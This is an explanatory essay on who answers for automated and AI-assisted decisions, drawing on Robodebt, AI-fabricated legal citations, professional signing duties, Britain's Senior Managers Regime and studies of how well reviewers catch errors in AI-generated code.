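In 2023, a Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet. Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, knew that the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, knowing that Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, wanted it. Morrison had failed in his duty to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful, according to a passage quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. But the Commission accepted that Marise Payne, the minister responsible for Campbell's department, was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

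Later investigations upheld only some of the allegations against individuals. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve public servants had breached its code of conduct 97 times. Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, but both had left their posts and could not be sanctioned. The commission did not uphold the allegation that Campbell had misled Cabinet. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading officials at Social Services, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two others. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

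The state paid far more than it had collected. The scheme recovered over A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, as Wilson and Brown report in *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*. A settlement in 2020 was worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025), though much of that was refunds and cancelled debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

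Six officials and politicians could not have paid A$475 million between them, so the victims needed a claim against the state. But taxpayers, including some of the people the scheme had wronged, funded the compensation. The benefits agency had emptied one victim's bank account of A$11,500 without warning, and the victim complained to Wilson and Brown that nobody was going to get in trouble.

Robodebt also suggests that the problem of many hands is not always as hard as it looks. Dozens of people worked on the scheme, but once investigators could compel them to produce documents and testify, it became fairly clear who had known what. The main failing of the most senior people was that they hid warnings or did not follow them up, rather than that they had no time to check.

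### When paying is cheaper than checking

Defenders of individual accountability object that an organisation can treat compensation as a running cost. Suppose an extra benefits officer costs £160 a day. Ten would cost £1,600, and if they caught all five mistakes, they would save claimants £2,000. An agency that had to compensate everyone would save money by hiring them. But if only one claimant in five notices the mistake and complains, the agency expects to pay £400 a day, so it saves £1,200 a day by not hiring them.

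A court could correct this by making each payment five times as large, which is one argument for punitive damages like those against Tesla. But nobody knows exactly how many people never complain. The law professor John Coffee also pointed out in 1981 that the fine needed to deter a company may be more than the company can pay. A public agency can pay, but the manager who set the quota loses nothing when the agency pays.

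A manager who will have to answer for the mistakes has a reason to tell her superiors that 500 letters are too many. If only the agency is held responsible, she annoys them and gains nothing by saying so. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson had avoided asking too closely how Robodebt would work because the other department resisted advice and the minister wanted the scheme.

Yet Wilson and Campbell already had personal duties under the public service code, and they still did not speak up. Perhaps the threat was too weak, since Campbell escaped any sanction by leaving. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former agency heads. It also recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions, so it evidently did not expect personal discipline to be enough.

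Petrin favours less personal liability, and would judge managers mainly by whether they set up suitable systems and controls. Managers would still be individually accountable under this approach, since one who gave an officer 500 letters a day would have to justify that decision. Petrin also cites a 2026 Australian judgment which held that company directors can't excuse themselves by saying they had too much information to cope with. The court pointed out that boards can control the information they receive, but this isn't true of the benefits officer.

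### Indemnifying the officer

The two kinds of accountability can work together, since the agency can pay the man while the manager explains what went wrong. They compete when one replaces the other, as when a prosecutor charges a driver but not the company, or a company pays a settlement so that its managers don't have to testify.

One way to combine individual and organisational responsibility is for the employer to indemnify the officer, promising to pay any damages and legal costs she incurs through her work. She may need this because vicarious liability lets the victim sue the employer but does not release the employee. In 1957 Britain's House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a fellow employee, had to reimburse their employer for the compensation. The employer's insurers had brought the claim. British insurers later agreed not to pursue most claims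 of this kind, but an officer would still be wise to get the indemnity in writing.

An indemnity that covered everything would bring back the original objection, because the officer would have no financial reason to refuse an impossible quota. British company law already bars companies from indemnifying their directors against criminal fines or regulatory penalties. An agency could similarly cover the officer's honest mistakes but not her penalty for hiding a known fault or lying to an investigator. She would then never have to pay for an error she had no time to find, but she would still have a reason to report the lack of time.

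This would protect her from liability but not from blame. A newspaper could still print her name, and her manager could still dismiss her for missing the mistake. The agency could reduce that risk by instead naming the person who set the quota.

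## Professions whose signature promises a personal check

The benefits officer's name is on every letter, but no rule specifies what she must do before she approves one, as rules in some professions do. A lawyer who signs a court document, an engineer who seals a drawing and a chief executive who certifies a company's accounts each promise something specific, and the law limits how much of the work behind that promise they can leave to others. These promises differ widely in how well they work when the signer can't check the work.

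### Lawyers and reasonable inquiry

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that lawyers file in federal civil cases. By presenting a document, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. She certifies this only to the best of her knowledge and belief, so she doesn't guarantee that it is correct, but she must have formed that belief after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances.

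An earlier version of the rule also made the signature certify that the signer had read the document. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch anyone who copied. It sued a competitor, claiming that the competitor's directory contained ten of the planted mistakes. A judge's clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses concerned and learned that nine of the ten entries contained no mistake. The Court upheld a penalty against Business Guides, which had signed some of the papers itself. The company's sincere belief in its claim was no excuse, because it could have made the same calls.

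In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges could penalise only the individual who signed, not the law firm, because Rule 11 was meant to impress on signers a personal responsibility they could not delegate. A 1993 amendment reversed this by making firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so Rule 11 already holds both a named person and an organisation responsible.

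The early case about AI is Mata v. Avianca (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued an airline, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, but he could not practise in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited, and several did not exist. Schwartz declared that he "could not fathom that ChatGPT could produce multiple fictitious cases", as *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) recounts. When the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the two men filed what looked like the judges' opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and indicated that he would have viewed the matter differently if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

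A lawyer may let almost anyone do the research and drafting. She may even rely to some extent on another lawyer, which the official notes to the 1983 version of Rule 11 list among the factors that affect whether an inquiry is reasonable. But she can't skip the inquiry because someone else was supposed to make it. In a 2025 case, two lawyers argued that they weren't responsible for motions a third had drafted. The judge replied that the duty is "nondelegable" and that blind reliance on another lawyer can violate the rule (LawNext, 2025). In 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas made every lawyer named in the signature blocks of two filings answer for AI-generated citations that nobody had checked.

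Judges distinguish between signers when they choose a penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers who broke professional rules in a Delaware federal case. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. That resembles what Enoch describes, except that this lawyer could have refused to sign a brief he had no time to read.

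England has no direct equivalent of Rule 11 for legal arguments, but its courts reach much the same result through lawyers' professional duties. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two High Court judges dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister for a homeless man seeking accommodation had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. They referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against misuse, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

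### False citations in 2026

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained material made up by AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion also misquoted real authorities. Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (2026) notes that the firm had detailed policies and compulsory training on AI, but people had not followed them, and a second review also missed the errors. Lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Opponents have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and supporters of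 AI debate want to give a second model the same incentive.

A Florida case from August shows that a promise to check can fail even when someone has done some checking. A lawyer filed a petition that cited a non-existent case and several real ones that did not support his argument. He said he normally has AI do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation himself. He claimed he had done so this time but had accidentally filed the wrong draft. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal rejected the excuse and referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

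The judges also read the draft he said he had meant to file. It left out the law that defeated his petition, though that law had been settled since at least 1979. He may have verified every citation the AI gave him, but he had not found out whether the argument was right.

Hopkins concludes in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that an approval should apply to one specific version of a document, so that nobody can replace the document unnoticed. He also describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never seen them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. People have a reason to forge a signature that promises a check, so those who rely on one may also have to confirm that it is genuine.

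In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a lawyer used AI to revise a brief, and his opponents pointed out that it contained invented citations and quotations. The next day he filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. It still cited a real case about using company money for personal benefit as authority for a general claim about fiduciaries' financial interests. Vice Chancellor Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

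The judge ordered the lawyer to explain who had checked the citations and how, and his firm to describe its AI policies and training. In effect, she asked him about the output check and the firm about the process check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports that she eventually fined him that amount and did not penalise the firm.

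Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed came from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to search (Vaquill, 2026). A separate British list had reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases by then (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

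These counts include only what courts noticed, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. His quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. He mainly credits better AI tools, which gives little support to the hope that penalties would make lawyers more careful. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) observes that Mata was supposed to be a cautionary tale. Testing whether signing makes people check better requires experiments.

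Unlike the benefits officer, these lawyers could have checked the AI's output. Hicks describes a free online tool that shows whether a cited case exists. If each lookup takes a minute, a lawyer could check forty citations in under an hour. The cases about invented citations are therefore evidence of neglect, and we can learn little from them about what happens when checking is impossible.

Other legal mistakes take more work to find. Hicks points out that someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument, and that perhaps only a lawyer who knows the client would notice a needless concession. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A competent lawyer can still find these errors, but it might take her two days instead of forty minutes,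 and clients who expect AI to make legal work cheaper may not want to pay for the extra time.

### Engineers and responsible charge

American states require licensed engineers to sign and seal the plans for many structures. An engineer may seal only her own work or work done under her "responsible charge", which the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines as direct control and personal supervision. Assistants can draw the plans and software can do the calculations, but the engineer has to direct the work as it is done. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished documents is not enough if the engineer was not involved in the design. The benefits officer would fail this test even with an hour to review each letter.

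Florida's licensing rules add a test close to answerability. The engineer must be able to answer questions about her engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that she was competent to make them. She is also responsible for the results of any software she uses. She can hand part of a design to a specialist, such as the maker of the roof trusses, but another licensed engineer then has to seal that part and take responsibility for it.

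The best-known failure of this system is the collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold.

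Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans, argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Missouri took away his licence and that of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Gillum had not done the detailed work himself, but the court treated the responsibility that came with his seal as something he could not delegate. As with the false citations, the check was well within the engineers' ability.

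### Executives and company accounts

The chief executive of a large company cannot reasonably be expected to check its accounts line by line, since a retailer, for example, may record millions of sales a day. Congress still wanted someone at the top to sign for the figures after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where senior executives denied knowing what had happened. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to do so in two separate certificates.

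Under section 302, each of them certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important untrue or misleading statements and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Each executive must also certify that she is responsible for the company's internal controls, that she has designed them so that important information reaches her, and that within the past 90 days she has evaluated how well they work. Without this second requirement, she could protect herself by knowing very little. She must also report her conclusions, and tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

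Section 302 replaces an impossible output check with a process check that an executive can carry out. The chief executive can delegate nearly all the testing, and many companies have lower managers sign certificates for their own divisions, but she must sign the conclusion herself. At the benefits office, the equivalent would be a manager who certified every quarter that she had tested the system, that its known weaknesses included handling self-employed claimants, and that she had told her superiors about these weaknesses.

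The comparison is limited because the certificate covers only errors big enough to matter to investors. A company's accounts can contain thousands of small errors and still be fair overall, but a benefits office can't treat the man's lost housing support as too small to matter just because the other 495 decisions that day were right.

Section 906 adds a shorter certificate that the report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing that this is false faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if she does so wilfully. Prosecutors first brought this charge against Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, which had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Several former finance chiefs testified that he knew, but he denied it, and a jury acquitted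 him in 2005. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The criminal penalty depends on what the executive knew and intended, which can be hard to prove, so the duty to test and report on the controls is more important.

### Doctors and decisions made in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to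 reject fifty claims.

Cigna disputed the report, saying the software simply matched codes without using AI, and pointed out that the patients had already received their treatment. But nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's approval added only a name to the software's result. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of one case go ahead. California passed a law in 2024 that stops insurers from letting AI reject care as medically unnecessary and requires a qualified clinician to make that decision. However, a clinician could obey such a law while spending 1.2 seconds on each claim, unless someone also regulates how clinicians review claims.

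Utah has taken a different approach with a pilot that started on 5 October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients from a short list of topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from that point checks only a weekly sample.

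The physician thus promises only that she has checked some of this week's prescriptions, rather than this one in particular. The evidence behind the first step is fairly weak. If the system got one prescription in a hundred wrong, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the first 100 contained no mistakes. The chance of no mistakes in 500 would be below 1%, so the second stage is much more informative, provided the physician recognises a wrong prescription when she sees one. Because she reviews prescriptions afterwards, some patients will already have started the wrong treatment, which is easier to accept for acne than for heart disease.

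### Work beyond the signer's skill

In all these professions, the signer usually has the skill to check the work and lacks only the time or the will. The value of the promise would be less clear if an AI system produced work that the signer could not judge even with unlimited time.

An engineer's seal means that she has checked the plans, so she could not honestly seal AI-generated plans she did not understand. Professional rules also forbid her to seal work in a field where she lacks competence. She would have to leave the plans unsealed or find a colleague who understood them. If no engineer did, nobody could seal them and the structure would not get built. Some good designs might be lost, but a seal would still show that an engineer had checked the plans.

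A lawyer's promise about the law would fail in much the same way, because she certifies that her arguments rest on existing law, and her duty of competence requires her to understand that law well enough to do so. She has more freedom with facts. Lawyers routinely file economic or medical evidence they couldn't have produced themselves, because an expert has signed the report and opponents can question that expert in court. They could not file an AI system's analysis this way unless a human expert could answer for it.

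The physician in Utah can check a sample of prescriptions because she knows how to treat acne. If the system prescribed treatments that no doctor could assess, the weekly sample would show how often a doctor agreed with it, but very little about whether it was right. Researchers could still measure whether patients recovered, but that would be a process check. No doctor could honestly approve an individual prescription on medical grounds.

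The chief executive's promise would survive best, because it never depended on her being able to check each entry. But it does depend on other people being able to. Auditors test a company's controls partly by comparing individual transactions with invoices and bank statements. If AI kept accounts that no auditor could follow, she could still sign the certificate, but neither she nor anyone else would have good grounds for believing it.

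## How Britain's senior manager rules apply to AI

Senior managers in British financial firms also answer for how work is done more than for each result. Suppose a bank buys an AI system to decide loan applications. The executive in charge of lending will never see most of the refusals, and the supplier won't let her inspect the model. If the bank breaks the rules and she did too little to prevent it, regulators can fine her or ban her from working in finance. In 2026, MPs, regulators and lawyers argued about how much an executive in her position would have to do.

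### What the Senior Managers Regime requires

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had concluded in 2013 that top bankers dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

Two regulators enforce Britain's senior manager rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers sound. Each firm divides its main activities among senior managers, whom a regulator must approve, and records what each manager answers for in a Statement of Responsibilities. Each manager must take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in her area.

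To penalise her under this duty, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, much as a shopkeeper must under the Food Safety Act, but dropped the idea in 2016. The regulator can't punish her merely because the system made a mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses one loan may not have broken any rule, but it probably has if it wrongly refuses self-employed applicants for months and nobody investigates.

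The FCA asks what a competent person would have done in the manager's position at the time, without hindsight. Examples of bad conduct in its guidance include accepting an implausible explanation without testing it and failing to get an independent expert's opinion where one was needed. A manager can delegate work, but she must choose a suitable person and keep overseeing them.

The penalties for a senior manager include public censure, a fine with no upper limit, and a ban from working in the industry. The firm can't pay an FCA fine for her. A separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

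It may be unclear which manager should answer for an AI system. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the regime has no dedicated AI role and that responsibility for AI often falls to the executive in charge of operations. At the bank, that person might run the software while the head of lending relies on its decisions and the head of risk approves the tests. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 72% of firms held their executive leadership accountable for AI, but that most named three or more accountable people or bodies. If the statements of responsibilities don't specify who is responsible for what, the regulator may have trouble proving that any one manager was responsible for the failure.

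### The Treasury Committee's request

The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, and six large AI and cloud companies also wrote to it, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation. The committee heard that a senior manager's duty to understand and control the risks in her area conflicts with the use of models that nobody can explain.

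The conflict is partial because the head of lending, like the head of the benefits agency, can test the model, limit its use and switch it off. But she couldn't give a refused applicant a proper reason, and she might not foresee how the model would treat a new kind of applicant.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the request as covering how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* describes it as covering the level of assurance expected from them. These could be different standards.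 Thorough tests might give a head of lending strong assurance about a model she doesn't understand, and an engineer who understands a model very well could still have no idea how it treats the self-employed.

Within days, lawyers were also calling on the FCA to fill gaps in its rules that could leave senior managers answering for AI failures, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*. The regulators did not want to write special rules for AI. They held that the existing rules already apply, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, and the FCA promised examples of good and poor practice instead. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, told the FCA that some of its members would welcome non-binding examples based on particular scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

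### The Mills Review and its five levels

In January the FCA also launched a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. It drew on 140 written submissions, and none of the firms argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability. In July, Mills (2026) agreed in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that the regime still applies, but found that it comes under strain as people hand more work to AI. The review divides this change into five levels, according to what the human still does.

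| Level | What the human does | Example | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms | Effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts together with AI | AI compares savings accounts as the user refines the search | Effectively |
| 3. Consultant | Decides after AI recommends | AI draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Effectively, though someone may need to challenge the AI's output |
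| 4. Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | AI prepares a transfer for approval | With increasing complexity, because oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | Monitors AI that acts within set limits | AI carries out transactions and keeps a log | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

At the fifth level, Mills writes, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". It remains clear because the Statement of Responsibilities names the same person however much the AI does. If the bank stops having staff approve each loan and lets the system approve them alone, the head of lending is still in charge of lending. Her accountability is harder to exercise because she has fewer chances to notice a mistake and step in, and less evidence to show a regulator who asks what she did. In the terms used here, she is as answerable as before, but it is harder to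 tell whether she is culpable.

Elsewhere Mills is less confident that accountability stays clear. He warns that the regulator may not always be able to identify "a de facto responsible party", and cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps. The two statements are compatible if the first is about who is named on the document and the second is about who controlled the outcome. But if the regulator could identify only the named manager, that manager could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an outcome they had little control over.

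The scale also leaves out how much work each person has. As an approver, the benefits officer would be at level four, where the regime is supposed to be under less strain than at level five. But with 58 seconds for each letter, she probably has less control than an observer who lets the system send the letters and spends her day investigating a sample of them. Mills does warn that oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack information or trust the model too readily. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that adding a human approver makes her system safer.

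Mills also thinks personal accountability could discourage firms from treating fines as a running cost in a race to adopt AI. But in his non-binding recommendations to the FCA's board, he asks the FCA to clarify how managers can demonstrate that they took reasonable steps. He also recommends that firms keep testing AI systems after they go into use, monitor them, and have controls that detect when a system exceeds its limits.

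### The FCA's examples and the lawyers' complaint

On 19 October the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples focus on how firms treat customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

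The FCA met the committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). His criticism is fair for AI systems that firms buy from outside providers. The FCA warned of "overreliance" on these providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026), but managers still have to work out how much reliance is too much.

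Any regulator would find it hard to tell a senior manager exactly how much testing is enough. A required number of tests might be excessive for a chatbot that explains opening hours and far too few for a system that refuses mortgages, and managers would have little reason to do more than the number. But without a precise standard, a cautious manager may turn down a system that would have treated customers better than her staff do. A careless manager can also argue that nobody told her what was expected. The uncertainty may protect her more than the cautious manager, because the regulator has to prove its case.

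In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page setting out its expectations for companies that build or use AI systems that can take actions themselves. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Hardly anyone had disputed that they answer for such systems.

### What firms know about the systems they use

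The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, presents the results of its fourth survey of the subject, conducted with the FCA. The results suggest that managers are far from understanding what they answer for. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about AI agents.

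Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from others, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Firms seem to know their own systems better. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they completely understood the AI they used and 46% said they only partly understood it. The Bank of England attributed this shortfall largely to models built by other companies.

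Firms are also buying a larger share of their most important AI systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. When firms explained what held them back from using such systems, 34% mentioned that they could see too little of how the systems work.

Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or trades. However, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. Some of those firms may already have reached the fifth level of the Mills Review, where an observer monitors a system acting within limits set in advance. That depends on whether anybody approves the agents' actions.

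The firms assessed their own knowledge, and those proud of their AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. If so, firms in general could understand their AI less well than the results suggest. The 24% figure is also hard to interpret, because a firm can sincerely believe it knows a system well and be wrong.

### Answering for the whole process

Officials at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, think that responsibility for the whole process matters more than having a human approve each output. Under this view, the head of lending would answer for the choice of model, the tests, the limits on the model's use and the response to complaints, whether or not a clerk clicks to approve each loan.

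This is close to the view that people can answer for work they never checked, but it works only if somebody does the process checks. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half said they monitored their systems continuously, and a similar share said they reviewed them periodically. A firm that removed its human approvers and had no monitoring would have nobody checking its AI systems or their outputs.

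An applicant whose loan the system wrongly refused would also need a way to challenge the decision and have somebody check it properly.

### Reasonable steps for a model nobody can inspect

The head of lending can test the model's decisions even though she can't examine how it works. She could ask experienced staff to carefully re-decide 2,000 old applications and compare their decisions with the model's. Suppose the model gets 20 wrong, and 12 of these are among the 200 self-employed applicants. The supplier's claim that the model is right 99% of the time would be true, but the model would be wrong about 6% of self-employed applicants and less than 0.5% of the others. She could then send self-employed applicants to a human and let the model decide the rest.

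The contract could require the supplier to notify the bank of each model update, so that the bank could repeat the test first. She might also ask for an independent expert's report and keep the old lending process ready in case she has to switch the model off. If the supplier refuses these terms, she can choose another supplier or use the model only for small loans. An executive like Park could escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent a violation. That argument is weak for someone who chose to buy a system she could not control, but stronger for a manager who has just inherited one, at least until she has had time to learn how it performs.

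The survey makes it harder to predict how a regulator would judge a manager who took the supplier's word for everything. She could argue that she did what others in her position were doing, since most firms rely mainly on suppliers' assurances. The FCA could reply that competent managers test what they are told, and that it had warned her with its October examples. The FCA's argument seems better for decisions as important as loans, where testing a few thousand old cases costs a firm fairly little money.

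No published enforcement case appears to have tested these arguments about AI. The closest involves Carlos Abarca, who was chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform. A technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent group had built the platform and was to run it. The platform failed at once, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. In particular, he had not made sure that the bank kept reassessing the supplier's capabilities or got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

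Abarca did not build the platform, and the PRA did not expect him to inspect every part of it. The case suggests that a manager who buys a technical system has to test the supplier's assurances, even when the supplier belongs to the same group. TSB's failure was obvious within hours, but a model could wrongly refuse a few self-employed people each day for years without anyone noticing. A regulator would then have to decide how hard the manager should have looked. Abarca settled, which reduced his fine from £116,600, so no tribunal ruled on how much assurance is enough.

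## How well people catch errors in AI work they must approve

A manager who has people approve each output relies on them to spot the wrong ones. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them AI work that contains known mistakes. In many of these experiments, reviewers catch fewer than half of the mistakes, even when they have the skill to check the work and far more than 58 seconds to do it.

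### Faulty code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of each person's tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic test and a comment explained why. In the last two, its code contained a mistake but passed the test. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove that the code was right.

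Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory test, but often those checks could not have exposed the mistake. One task called for a function that adds up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the mistake, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the mistake but did not recognise what it meant. The benefits officer could similarly confirm that the sums in a letter add up without learning that the system had left out a payslip.

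People who missed the mistake were also usually confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. An employer therefore can't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rates also depended heavily on the mistake, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so an employer could not apply the 39% figure to other work.

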